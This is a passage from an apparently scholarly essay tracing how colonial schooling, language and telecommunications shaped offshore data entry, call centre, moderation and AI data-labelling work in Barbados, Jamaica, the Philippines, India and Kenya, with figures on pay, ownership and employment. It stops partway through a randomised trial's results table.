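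Cable and Wireless remained in the Caribbean after the empire ended. In 1988 it had agreements with every government in the eastern Caribbean and owned 65 per cent of the firm that handled Barbados's international calls. Dawkins found that it had modern equipment and more than enough capacity, but charged high prices. One high-speed line to the United States, enough for about a thousand typists, cost $8,000 to $10,000 a month. Would-be competitors proposed "teleports", satellite stations that would bypass the company, and claimed they could offer an equivalent service for $400. Others scoffed at that figure. Cable and Wireless managers regarded teleports as a thinly disguised North American attempt to take over their business, and a promoter who had tried to build one concluded that there was no alternative to working with the company.

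The telecommunications monopoly's high prices were a minor problem for large data entry firms. Telecommunications accounted for 7.3 per cent of costs at one successful plant in Barbados, while labour and supervision accounted for about 42 per cent. The monopoly may have hurt small firms more, since they had fewer typists to share the cost of a line. Bibby (1997) reports in *Offshore Information Processing in Barbados* that the island's investment agency had by then negotiated a 50 per cent discount for information companies.

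Britain had left Barbados the English language and a telephone company, but most of the data-entry customers were North American. Some British publishers, including Oxford University Press and Macmillan, had texts prepared in Barbados through a Californian firm. Bibby watched a woman there working on a document from Britain's National Rivers Authority, and remarked that some of the publishers did not necessarily know where their work went. Bibby also sensed some weariness among Barbadians that Britain had turned towards Europe after exploiting the island for generations.

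### Jamaica's Digiport

Jamaica, independent from Britain since 1962, had lower wages than Barbados and about nine times as many people, but its telephone network was poor. In 1986 the network had 3.2 subscribers for every 100 inhabitants and met about half the demand for lines, according to JICA, Japan's development agency.

Edward Seaga's government decided to build good telecommunications connections for exporters first. According to the United Nations, Jamaica Digiport International, a satellite facility for data companies, began in February 1988 as a joint venture of the American company AT&T, Cable and Wireless, and Telecommunications of Jamaica. AT&T and Cable and Wireless took 35 per cent each, Tech Monitor reported. The facility mainly served the Montego Bay Free Zone, an export processing zone, where exporters get tax and regulatory advantages. According to Duncker's *International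 Regime, Domestic Politics and Telecommunications Technology*, the government presented the $2 million project in September 1988 as Jamaica's official entry into the information industry.

A typist in the zone could send data to the United States while many Jamaicans were waiting for a telephone. Colonial railways that ran from mines to ports had served exporters in a similar way. This time an elected government made the choice, in order to create jobs. It did not escape the old monopoly, because Cable and Wireless was a partner in the new facility, and Telecommunications of Jamaica later became Cable & Wireless Jamaica.

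Jamaica's data entry firms employed about 500 people in 1985. According to Bibby, Dennis Pantin, who wrote the trade union report on wages, estimated a decade later that offshore processing employed about 3,500 people in Jamaica and 2,300 in Barbados. Digiport probably contributed to Jamaica's growth, though companies were already planning to expand before it existed. Nearshore Americas' *Digiport in Jamaica* credits the project with nearly 100,000 jobs in three years, which is impossible to reconcile with Pantin's estimate.

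### Cheaper typists and better jobs

In 1985 most experts whom OTA consulted expected good scanners to end the industry, and OTA estimated that it would last another 15 to 20 years. Low wages delayed its end. One Philadelphia firm had bought a scanner, found it inaccurate and too expensive to use, given it to a university and gone back to typists in Madras. United Airlines was already reading about 60 per cent of its ticket stubs by machine in 1988, but to read more it would have needed costly equipment in every airport it served. Airlines replaced paper tickets with electronic records in the 1990s and 2000s.

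Barbados faced competition from cheaper typists abroad before it faced competition from cheap scanners. Digital Imaging, a Californian firm that worked for British publishers, moved basic keying from Barbados to Mexico and China. In China it could afford to have each text typed two or three times, while staff in Barbados checked the quality. "Keyboarding in Barbados is not competitive," its senior vice president told Bibby. American unions had warned in the 1980s that companies would leave as soon as wages rose, and for the simplest work they were largely right. But Digital Imaging kept about 300 people in Barbados preparing scientific texts with complicated formulae.

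Barbados's investment agency wanted more of this better-paid work. Caribbean Data Services had expanded from processing airline tickets to handling insurance claims and accounting, and a Canadian insurer processed claims nearby. Even so, Pantin estimated that data entry still made up 88 per cent of offshore work in Barbados, compared with 76 per cent in Jamaica.

A few workers advanced. Danielle's friend Marcelle became a manager at another data company, while Danielle left to run a bar and shop from home. Dawkins reported that experienced keyers could become supervisors, but advised companies to look for plant managers among West Indians with American degrees, at $40,000 to $60,000 a year, roughly ten times a keyer's pay. Most of the jobs finding customers and writing the software were in the United States. Dawkins warned that it was not enough for poor countries to sell data and buy back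 organised information, as they had once sold raw materials and bought manufactured goods. Prebisch had objected to the same division of labour forty years earlier.

Local companies found it hard to change this. In 1988 Dawkins judged that no Barbadian firm except American's subsidiary could manage an integrated data entry and processing business. By 1997 the work at CAST, a locally owned company, was still data entry. The company typed CVs for American employment agencies and passed some of the work to women at home. The government had higher hopes for Total Technology Solutions, a software company that was supposed to train Barbadian programmers, but its owners were American and Indian, and most of its programmers came from India.

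## The Philippines and India: English schooling, call centres and software

English-language office work for foreign clients employs millions of people in the Philippines and India, whereas data entry in Barbados and Jamaica employed a few thousand. English came to the Philippines with American rule and to India with British rule. In both countries, foreign companies later found educated people who spoke it and would work for a fraction of American or British wages. Yet the two industries are very different. Kleibert (2015), in *Expanding Global Production Networks*, compared them using 40 interviews and figures from industry associations:

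| 2012 | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time workers | 2,175,000 | 772,000 |
| Annual export revenue | $69 billion | $13 billion |
| Revenue per worker | $31,700 | $16,800 |
| Largest line of work | IT services, 58 per cent of export revenue | Call centres, 66 per cent of export revenue |
| Ownership | Mostly Indian firms | More than 90 per cent foreign equity |

The associations defined the industry slightly differently, but the gap in ownership is too wide for their definitions to explain. Indian companies such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services compete worldwide, while Filipinos in this industry mostly work for foreign firms.

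### English for many and English for a few

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and then fought a war against Filipinos who wanted independence. In 1901 the colonial government set up free public primary schools that taught in English, and about 500 American teachers arrived that August on the army transport ship *Thomas*. During more than three centuries of Spanish rule, only a small minority of Filipinos had learned Spanish. English spread much faster, and in the 1939 census about 27 per cent of the population said they could speak it, though many spoke it badly. A commission under the American educationist Paul Monroe had found in 1925 that most pupils left school after a few years and read English poorly.

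Philippine governments kept English after independence in 1946. From 1974, schools taught science and mathematics in English and most other subjects in Filipino. The English that call centres look for today therefore comes partly from the policies of independent governments, as secondary schooling did in Barbados.

Britain never tried to teach English to most Indians. In 1835 Thomas Macaulay, a member of the governor-general's council, argued for educating a small class who could interpret between the British and the people they ruled. An engineering college opened at Roorkee in 1847 to train men for canals and other public works. The first universities opened in 1857 in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras, the ports from which Britain governed.

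Caste strongly affected who got a place. Castes are hereditary groups that Hindu tradition ranks by status, with Brahmins at the top and Dalits, whom others once treated as untouchable, at the bottom. Brahmins already had a tradition of literacy, and many moved early into English colleges and government offices. Around 1900 they were about 3 per cent of the population of the Madras Presidency, the large province around Madras, but well over half of its graduates.

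At India's first census after independence, in 1951, only about 18 per cent of people could read and write in any language. Independent India then put elite colleges ahead of primary schools for decades, so colonial rule does not explain everything that followed. According to Kleibert's figures from the 2000s, almost half of Indian women were still illiterate, while more than 95 per cent of Filipino men and women could read. Some 28 per cent of young Filipinos went on to higher education, compared with 16 per cent of Indians. But nine in ten Philippine colleges were private, most of these had no accreditation, and fewer than a tenth of the academic staff had doctorates.

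English is still scarce enough in India to bring much higher pay. According to Chin and Prakash, about 11 per cent of Indians reported knowing it in the 1991 census. *Returns to English-language skills in India*, which they wrote with Mehtabul Azam, estimates from a 2005 household survey that men who spoke English fluently earned 34 per cent more an hour than men of similar age, schooling, social group and region who spoke none. Men who spoke a little earned 13 per cent more. The gap for fluent speakers was as large as the gain from finishing secondary school, though some of it may come from family connections, which surveys capture badly.

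### How the Philippines became a call centre country

Filipinos had spoken English for decades, but phoning across the Pacific was too expensive for anyone to hire them to answer calls from the United States. The government of Fidel Ramos, president from 1992 to 1998, opened the telephone business to new companies. Competition for long-distance calls began in 1995 and brought prices down.

In the same year, the Special Economic Zone Act created an agency that could designate sites as export processing zones. Firms there paid no income tax for some years, then a 5 per cent tax on gross income in place of most other taxes. The agency later lowered the minimum size, so that a single floor of a Manila office tower could count as a zone. According to Kleibert, the country had no such IT parks or centres in 1999 and 168 in 2012. The government also exempted the industry from limits on foreign ownership,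 and the Asian financial crisis of 1997 had made offices cheap.

AOL, an American internet company, was one of the earliest investors. In 1997 it began serving customers in the United States from a free zone on a former American military base. The United States had kept bases in the Philippines until 1992, almost half a century after independence. Larger American contractors such as Convergys and Sykes followed, most of which had experience in India. Around 2010 the Philippines overtook India in call centre work.

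Kleibert attributes this partly to what is often called a "cultural affinity" with the United States, and to an accent that American callers find neutral. This explanation depends on which English-speaking power ruled the country, not only on its people speaking English. It is plausible, but Kleibert does not test it, and the industry also uses it to attract clients. *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), a brochure from the industry association IBPAP, uses the same phrase and puts North America's share of the business at 65 to 70 per cent. That share is limited evidence for the explanation, because American companies are also India's largest customers, and the United States never ruled India.

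Colonial schooling did not supply workers ready for the job. Call centres hired fewer than one in ten applicants, and companies complained to Kleibert about graduates' English, among other things. Until a reform in the 2010s, Filipinos entered university after only ten years of school, two fewer than in most countries.

### Moderators and taskers

Content moderation came to the Philippines through the same outsourcing firms. In 2014 the journalist Adrian Chen described in *Wired* how employees of TaskUs, an American contractor, worked in Bacoor, near Manila, checking photographs for the anonymous posting app Whisper and deleting pornography, gore and sexual solicitation. Moderation companies claimed that close cultural ties to the United States, their former colonial ruler, helped Filipinos judge what Americans would find offensive. Resetting a customer's password requires no such judgement,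 so American influence, if it matters at all, probably matters more in moderation than in ordinary call centre work.

IBPAP lists "trust and safety", the industry's name for moderation and related work, among its established services, but does not count the workers who do it separately.

Data labelling reached the Philippines mainly through Remotasks, a website that Filipinos began using in 2017. Its owner, Scale AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2016, used the site to produce much of the labelled data it sold to AI developers and the US Defense Department. The Washington Post's *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in ‘digital sweatshops’* (2023) describes Filipinos working at home, in internet cafes and in crowded offices in Cagayan de Oro, a city on the southern island of Mindanao. They picked out pedestrians in street videos and corrected text for chatbots. Former employees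 put the number of Filipinos on Remotasks at 10,000 or more.

Reviewers checked each finished task several times before a team in the United States evaluated it. If the reviewers rejected it, the tasker might have to redo it, receive as little as 2 per cent of the price, or get nothing. Of the 36 current and former taskers whom The Post interviewed, 34 had seen payments delayed, reduced or cancelled. Charisse, who was 23, spent four hours on a task that was meant to pay $2 and received 30 cents. Benz lost more than $150 when Remotasks closed his account. Scale told the newspaper that late payments were "exceedingly rare". The 36 were not a random sample, but reporters also read internal messages in which supervisors repeatedly announced late or missing payments, so Scale's description is hard to believe.

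Pay had been much better at first. Taskers remembered earning $200 in some weeks, in a country where the minimum wage was $6 to $10 a day, depending on the region. Rates collapsed in 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela. A former employee said pay for some tasks had fallen from $10 to less than one cent. American rule may have helped bring the work to Mindanao, but it did not protect Filipinos once people elsewhere could do the same tasks for less.

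Because Remotasks treated taskers as self-employed, the minimum wage did not apply to them. Rappler's *PH labor inspectors so far unable to monitor Filipinos* (2023) covered a budget hearing that September, at which a congressman speaking for the labour department suggested that inspectors could not check the work because the employer was foreign. This was a weak excuse, because Scale had set up a Philippine company, Smart Ecosystem Philippines, in 2019. It employed several hundred salaried staff and had at least seven sites in Cagayan de Oro. About 900 taskers worked in shifts in one of its buildings. Inspectors could have visited, though it is less clear which rules they could have enforced. The department was also stretched. In seven months, its roughly 1,210 inspectors had checked minimum wage payments at 23,420 of about 102,000 establishments.

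In March 2024 Scale's platform Remotasks shut out workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, according to a report cited by the journalist Jon Gold. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. OpenAI stopped using Scale within days, though Fortune (2025) reported that it was already leaving, partly because it wanted more specialised data. Scale then restructured the division that prepared training data for chatbots, which it had expanded "too quickly", according to a company email quoted in TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*.

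The Philippines still has no special rules for such work. In July 2026 the government was considering how to implement a new International Labour Organization convention on platform work, the first binding treaty of its kind, according to observatory.ph's *Resilient Platform Work PH Launches Report on Philippine Platform Labor* (2026). The same article estimates that 1.7 million Filipinos work through all kinds of online and mobile platforms. The Post had reported an informal government estimate that more than 2 million did "crowdwork" for AI alone, which must be far too high. In October, an economist quoted in Newsbytes.PH's *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (2026) complained that official labour statistics are not detailed enough to identify the people who support the AI industry.

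*Profiling Platform Workers in the Philippines* (Jandoc, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) analysed a national survey from 2025 and found that platform workers were unusually young, urban and well educated. Paul, one of the taskers in Cagayan de Oro, had started full time straight after university. He told The Post in July 2023 that he had decided to quit, but a month later he was still doing the work.

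### Growth in Manila and decline elsewhere

By IBPAP's count, the wider outsourcing industry in the Philippines grew from 1.15 million workers in 2016 to 1.89 million in 2025, and the association expects 1.94 million for 2026. Contact centres and related office services accounted for 1.68 million of the 2025 total, having added about 60,000 people that year.

The Philippine Statistics Authority (2023) counted only 849,058 workers in the industry in 2021, when IBPAP counted 1.45 million. Part of the gap may arise because statisticians classify banks and other companies that run their own service centres under different industries. Both counts rose between 2020 and 2021, so the industry's growth is more certain than its size. Average pay in the official survey was 440,411 pesos in 2021, or about $9,000. That figure includes managers, but it is well over twice what a full-time minimum-wage worker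 in Manila would earn, which helps explain why so many graduates want these jobs.

AMRO, a research organisation that monitors East Asian economies, estimates that the industry accounted for 3.8 per cent of Philippine employment in 2024 and that its revenue equalled 8.2 per cent of GDP. The second figure somewhat overstates the industry's contribution to GDP, because revenue includes what firms spend on rent, equipment and other inputs.

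Call centre employment is falling worldwide. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported in October 2026 that it was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak and had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, call centre work has stalled or shrunk since ChatGPT appeared, while other office work has grown. Only 10.8 per cent of workers who leave call centre jobs move into technical support, software or similar jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

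These figures are consistent with the Philippine ones, because a country can gain jobs while the world total falls, particularly if clients are closing more expensive centres elsewhere. The Philippine category is also broader, since it includes accounting, personnel work and content moderation. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan says that a rising total cannot show how many people the industry would have hired without AI.

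The Philippine outsourcing industry once aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028. Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, reports that IBPAP now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The lower figure would mean fewer jobs than in 2025. Proposals in the United States to keep call centres at home could also reduce hiring, whatever happens with AI.

Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may increase trade in office work by making it easier to work across languages. This might help call centres worldwide but hurt the Philippines. If software can translate conversations live or change an accent, clients will have less reason to pay for the English that Philippine schools have taught since 1901.

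### From programmers abroad to Indian companies

India's outsourcing industry began with computer programming in the 1970s and 1980s. Sending data or speech across the ocean was slow and expensive, so Indian companies sent programmers instead. They recruited the programmers, arranged their visas and placed them in clients' offices in the United States or Europe for some months. Under this arrangement, which the industry called "body shopping", the client paid the company for the programmers' time, and the company paid the programmers far less than an American would have cost.

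Several things later allowed the programmers to stay in India. Texas Instruments opened a design centre in Bangalore in 1985 with its own satellite link. From 1991 the government set up Software Technology Parks with tax breaks and subsidised infrastructure. In the late 1990s, companies worldwide needed people to check old programs that stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. This dull, plentiful work introduced many American companies to Indian firms. Telecommunications companies also laid far too much fibre-optic cable during the internet boom, which made connections cheap after the crash.

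By then the six largest Indian firms were well established, having been founded between 1968 and 1986, according to Kleibert. Tata Consultancy Services came out of an old industrial group, and engineers started Infosys. Foreign companies also set up offices in India, and some of these became independent suppliers. General Electric's became Genpact and British Airways' became WNS. Britain was thus among the early buyers, but the United States, which never ruled India, became the biggest.

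The work clustered in a few cities. Bangalore already had a science institute dating from 1909 and state-owned aircraft, telephone and electronics factories, most of them built after independence. The states of Karnataka, Andhra Pradesh, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu let private colleges train large numbers of engineers, and much of the industry settled there.

### Languages, English and IT jobs

Shastry (2012), in *Human Capital Response to Globalization*, tested whether English helps explain where these jobs went. People also learn English when IT firms arrive, so comparing districts with many and few English speakers would not settle the question. Shastry instead used differences in India's mother tongues, which made English easier to acquire in some places than others before the industry existed.

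Indians who want to deal with people from other regions usually learn either Hindi or English. Punjabi speakers can learn Hindi fairly easily because the two languages are closely related, but Tamil belongs to a different family, so Tamil speakers lack that advantage. Hindi also met with resentment. When the national government prepared to make it the sole official language in 1965, deadly riots broke out in Madras state, and English stayed in official use. For both reasons, English is a relatively attractive choice in districts whose languages are very different from Hindi. Shastry compared how these districts and others developed as India opened to foreign trade.

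IT jobs and school enrolment grew more in districts where English was easier to learn. In the working paper, Shastry also found that the pay advantage of skilled workers rose less in these districts, probably because more young people stayed in education and employers did not have to offer as much to hire each of them. New export jobs often widen the gap between educated workers and everyone else, but here the growth in schooling partly offset this.

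The distances between Indian languages are much older than British rule, so Shastry's result does not depend on where the British built schools. It shows how much English benefited a district, given that colonial rule had made it one of the two common languages. But languages far from Hindi are concentrated in the south, where several states also expanded engineering colleges early, which may explain part of the result. Shastry controlled for other differences between districts, but Morgan Kelly's warning about causes that vary smoothly across a map applies to languages as much as to settler deaths. Gurugram and Noida, two of the country's main outsourcing centres, are also in Hindi-speaking states, next to Delhi.

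### Labelling for American shops at night

Some of the newer AI work has gone outside the big cities. For *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two labelling centres in small Indian cities or towns in the summer of 2022. Both belonged to the network of a Bangalore-based company that found clients and passed on the work. The lead researcher spent 160 hours at the centres, sitting beside annotators, attending training sessions and riding the bus with them. Most annotators were in their twenties and came from the surrounding area. They had bachelor's or master's degrees, and more than half of the employees were women.

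Nearly 100 people at one centre in India worked for a company that ran shops without cashiers, mostly in rich countries. Cameras and software tracked what each customer took off the shelves and billed them for it. When the software lost track of a shopper or a product, an annotator corrected the error within moments. The corrections were also used as training data to improve the software.

The client paid for a number of workers and told the centre each week how many it wanted on each shift. The night shift, from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., was the largest because shops in North America were busiest then. In one sample week, it needed 37 people on Monday and 43 on Sunday. Sports matches required extra staff so that fans could leave stadium shops without queueing. Annotators had six days off a month, often on separate weekdays.

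Other clients paid for a quantity of work, such as 50,000 tasks a day. Every evening, managers told clients how many tasks had come in, how many the team had finished, and how many people had worked and for how long. When the client's tool broke down for three hours, managers had to explain the lost time in the report. Staff also had hourly targets and an average handling time, a call-centre measure of how long an agent spends on each call. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that clients use these counts to control work they never see, and that the counts leave out the judgement annotators need. The American airline that had efficiency figures sent back to Barbados in the 1980s managed its keyers there in much the same way.

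Many of the centres' team leaders and managers had started as annotators. But the head office still did most of the work of finding clients and negotiating contracts.

### Caste and gender in technology jobs

Indian software companies say they hire on merit, and in a narrow sense this seems largely true. In an experiment published in 2009, Abhijit Banerjee, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues sent 3,160 invented applications to 371 job openings in and around Delhi, varying the surnames to suggest different castes. They found no sign that employers preferred upper castes for software jobs. Call centres, however, called back upper-caste applicants more often than those from the "Other Backward Classes", a large official category of disadvantaged castes between the upper castes and the Dalits. They also called back upper-caste applicants more often than Dalits, but the gap was smaller.

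Even so, software engineers come mostly from a narrow part of society. Carol Upadhya, an anthropologist who studied the industry in Bangalore, reported in 2007 that most were urban, middle-class and from upper or middle castes. This can be true alongside the experiment's finding because much of the selection happens before anyone applies. An applicant needs an engineering degree and good English, and both are easier to get in a family that has had them for generations. The experiment also measured only the first reply. Surinder Jodhka and Katherine Newman interviewed 25 personnel managers around the same time, and many said they asked candidates about their "family background", a question that can easily favour people from families like the manager's own.

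In *The Caste of Merit* (2019), the anthropologist Ajantha Subramanian traces this pattern to colonial engineering education. The British treated engineering as a path into state service, and upper castes who had kept away from manual crafts took it up as a profession. In her account, colonial rule extended an existing caste hierarchy into a new kind of job. After independence, many of their descendants entered the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most selective engineering colleges, and came to attribute their success in the entrance exam to talent alone. The government reserved places there for Dalits and indigenous groups in 1973 and for the Other Backward Classes in 2008, but private employers have no such quotas.

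English schooling has also weakened caste in one respect. The economists Kaivan Munshi and Mark Rosenzweig studied families in a part of Bombay where parents could choose schools that taught in English or in Marathi, the local language. Lower-caste boys tended to go to Marathi schools, because relatives and neighbours could get them factory and dock jobs for which English was useless. Few women had held such jobs, so these contacts were of little help to girls. When office work began to pay better in the 1990s, lower-caste girls moved into English schools faster than their brothers and were better prepared for the new jobs.

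Even so, women hold only about a third of Indian technology jobs, by the industry's own figures, and a smaller share of the senior ones. Most workers in the two labelling centres were women, which suggests that women are more common where pay is lower, as they were among the keyers in Barbados, but two centres are too few to establish this. No study appears to have measured the caste of data annotators across India. Such a study could show whether small-town labelling brings in groups that the software companies have missed, or just the local graduates with the best English.

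### Why India has stronger local firms

Kleibert calls ownership the most striking difference between the Indian and Philippine industries and says the reasons for it are poorly understood. Some interviewees in both countries attributed it to character, saying that Indians are enterprising while Filipinos prefer to be employees. This explanation is doubtful because, as Kleibert points out, Filipinos are very active as freelancers and small business owners.

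Population size is a simpler explanation. India has about twelve times as many people as the Philippines, so even a school system that failed most children produced enough engineers for several large companies. But the Philippine industry was larger relative to population, and size does not explain why foreigners own it.

Government policy probably explains part of that. India restricted foreign companies in the 1970s, and IBM left in 1978. Indian firms then had years to learn without their strongest competitor. The Philippines invited foreign companies in, with tax breaks and full ownership, when American contractors already knew how to run a call centre abroad. Filipino firms had to compete with them from the beginning, and foreign companies bought several that did well. The Indian state provided protection, public colleges and technology parks, although Indian executives told Kleibert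 that their industry grew "despite the government".

India's colleges also helped its software industry grow. The first IIT opened in 1951, and the Soviet Union, West Germany, the United States and Britain each helped to build one of the institutes. Ghose (2026), in *Trade, Internal Migration, and Human Capital*, finds that IT employment responded more strongly to foreign demand for software in Indian districts with more colleges nearby. American rule had left the Philippines with many colleges too, but they were better at teaching English than at training engineers.

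Migrants gave Indian firms contacts with clients. Many Indian engineers studied or worked in the United States, and some returned to start companies or stayed and sent business to India. Close to 10 million Filipinos also worked abroad, but mostly as domestic workers, sailors, builders and in other jobs with no link to outsourcing. Only 1 per cent of them held managerial, administrative or technical jobs in the United States. Colonial history may have contributed to this difference, since American-style nursing schools prepared generations of Filipinos for work in US hospitals, where nurses are rarely in a position to award software contracts.

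Comparing India with Pakistan helps test whether British schooling explains India's software industry. Britain ruled the two together until 1947 and left Pakistan with English as an official language, laws similar to India's, and a university and an engineering college in Lahore. Pakistan exports software and freelance work but has no company nearly as large as Tata Consultancy Services. British schooling was therefore not enough to produce a company of that size, although Pakistan is also smaller, poorer and less stable than India. Two or three countries with so many differences between them are too few to show how much each cause contributed.

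The evidence is weakest on why wealthy Filipinos did not build outsourcing companies. The country's family conglomerates had the money to do so but invested it in property, telephones and power, and earned rent and fees from foreign outsourcing firms. According to Kleibert, only the Ayala group tried call centre work for foreign clients on any scale, by buying into an American company, Stream. Convergys, an American competitor, bought Stream in 2014.

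## Kenya: data work for OpenAI and Meta

Britain ruled Kenya until 1963, but the best-known buyers of Kenyan data work, OpenAI and Meta, are American. Like India, Kenya sells work in English to companies from a country that never ruled it. Kenya was also a settler colony with a harsh labour system. Parts of that system probably affect who does data work today, though other parts merely resemble it.

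### Land, taxes and the kipande

The colonial government reserved about 3 million hectares of the highlands for Europeans. It moved many of the Africans who lived there onto reserves, while others stayed as labourers on settlers' farms. Settlers wanted cheap workers, but people who could grow their own food had little reason to work for them. The government introduced a hut tax in 1901 and a poll tax for men without huts in 1910, so families needed cash. In 1919 the governor, Edward Northey, told officials and chiefs to encourage young men to leave the reserves for work on European farms.

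From about 1920, African men also had to carry a kipande, a registration paper with their fingerprints and a record of their jobs. Many kept it in a metal case hung from the neck. They could not lawfully take another job until their employer had signed it, so the police could trace and arrest men who had walked out. The government abolished the kipande in the late 1940s after years of protest.

Europeans, Asians and Africans went to separate schools in colonial Kenya, and the government spent far more on each European child. Most African pupils left after a few years with little English. A small group went on to secondary schools such as Alliance, which Protestant missions opened near Nairobi in 1926. Kikuyu parents founded independent schools in the 1930s, partly because they wanted their children to learn more English than the missions taught. The government closed many of these schools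 during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s.

English has the clearest connection to present-day data work, because contractors have required it and some of the work consists of reading it. As in Barbados and the Philippines, though, much of the schooling came after independence. Kenyan governments expanded teaching in English and abolished primary school fees in 2003.

Nairobi's dominance also dates partly from colonial rule. The British founded the city in 1899 as a depot on the railway from Mombasa to Lake Victoria, and soon moved their administration there. Universities and company offices followed. But the first undersea fibre-optic cables reached Kenya only in 2009, and without them large-scale data work would have been slow and expensive.

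The connection with land is less certain. After independence the government bought out many settlers, but much of the land went to people with money or connections, and many poor families moved to Nairobi's informal settlements, where contractors later recruited. Unequal land ownership may therefore have increased the number of people looking for data work. No study seems to have checked whether data workers' families lost land to settlers. Kenya's population has also grown from about 9 million in 1963 to more than 50 million, which would have made land scarce anyway.

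The kipande's resemblance to the software that logs a data worker's every pause is probably a coincidence. Neither Barbados nor India had a kipande, yet American Airlines monitored its typists in Barbados just as closely, and clients of Indian labelling centres count tasks by the hour. Kenyan data workers can also quit without fear of arrest, but a shortage of better jobs keeps them in bad ones.

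### A company that set out to hire the poor

Leila Janah, an American entrepreneur, founded Samasource in 2008 as a non-profit to bring computer work to poor people. It became the best-known example of impact sourcing, outsourcing that companies and donors present as a way to give poor or excluded people formal jobs. According to *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), Janah helped the Rockefeller Foundation develop the idea. The company later shortened its name to Sama, became a for-profit business and raised about $85 million from investors. By 2023 it had between 2,000 and 4,000 employees in East Africa at any one time.

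Donors paid for much of the early growth. In *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, Vota (2026) recalls that the Rockefeller Foundation pledged nearly $100 million in 2013 to a programme for digital jobs in Africa. The theory was that workers would pick up skills, leave for better jobs within about two years and make room for others. Clients cared less about the social benefit, which they told researchers was "the cherry on top".

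Sama's head office was in San Francisco, and its workers were in Kenya, Uganda and India. Britain once ruled all three countries, and English is an official language in each. One company's choices are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that language influences where companies send this work.

Getting this work also depended on schooling. Applicants for Sama's training course in Nairobi needed a secondary school certificate and good English. Of the 46 people whom Muldoon and colleagues interviewed at Sama, some of them managers, 30 had a university degree. A manager in Gulu, in northern Uganda, said the centre had hired only graduates for the past year because they learned the work faster. According to Sama's records, 70 per cent of its impact sourcing hires in Nairobi had lived on less than $1.90 a day. Hires can be both graduates and poor where graduates are out of work, but people whom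 the school system had failed were unlikely to benefit.

### Where OpenAI's $12.50 an hour went

In 2021 OpenAI wanted software that could detect descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, so that its chatbot would not repeat them to users. From that November, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, where about three dozen people labelled them to train the software. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in Time magazine, describes the deal using payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the employees.

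The contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour. Most of the labellers were "agents", the lowest grade. They had a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, about $70 more for handling explicit material, and commission if they met targets for speed and accuracy. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, earned more. Dividing each hourly figure by 12.50 gives the worker's share:

| Hourly pay after tax | Amount | Share of OpenAI's $12.50 |
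|---|---|---|
| Agent, lowest (Perrigo) | $1.32 | 10.6 per cent |
| Agent who exceeded every target (Perrigo) | $1.44 | 11.5 per cent |
| Quality analyst who met every target (Perrigo) | $2.00 | 16.0 per cent |
| Lowest figure given by Sama | $1.46 | 11.7 per cent |
| Highest figure given by Sama | $3.74 | 29.9 per cent |

Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74, but said that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the remaining 89 per cent was not all profit. Even if every hour of an agent's work had required a full hour from an analyst on $2, a generous assumption since agents outnumbered analysts, the two together would have taken home only about 27 per cent of what OpenAI paid.

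The three contracts were worth about $200,000. If OpenAI had spent the full amount on hourly work, it would have bought 16,000 hours, for which workers earning $1.32 to $2 an hour would have taken home between $21,000 and $32,000 in total. OpenAI paid only about $150,000, by its own account, because Sama stopped the work early.

At the time, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama's lowest figure is below this, although the comparison is slightly unfair to the company if the minimum wage is before tax. Typists in Barbados already earned about $2.10 an hour in 1985, not adjusted for inflation.

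The two companies and the workers also disagree about the workload. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said it was 70, or one every eight minutes or so. Passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000. All four employees interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful, whereas Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could refuse tasks without penalty. Four anonymous interviews are limited evidence about a team of three dozen, so the documented pay figures are more reliable than either account of the workload.

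In February 2022 Sama also began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 for $787.50, about 56 cents each, and classed some of them as child sexual abuse in its billing document. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect such material and had not opened the images. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI within weeks. Managers told staff they did not want to expose them to such content again. Several employees said they were also told that Time's report on Sama's work for Facebook, published that month, had prompted the decision. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One labeller recalled telling management that the work "was a way to provide for our families".

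### What the jobs did for people's incomes

The best evidence on whether such jobs help people comes from a randomised trial that began before the OpenAI contract. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) followed 1,115 applicants to Sama's training course, which taught basic digital skills for five hours a day over ten days. The researchers randomly assigned 281 to a control group that got no training, 286 to training alone, and 548 to training and a referral for a job at Sama. People in the last group still had to pass interviews, and about half worked there at some point.

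The final survey took place about two and a half years later, on average:

| Outcome | Control group | Training only, difference from control | Training and referral, difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings, in shillings | 13,440 | +2,033 | +4,973 |
| Unemployed | 30 per cent | −1 percentage point | −10 percentage points |
| Hours worked a week | 27.3 | +0.7 | +6.0 |

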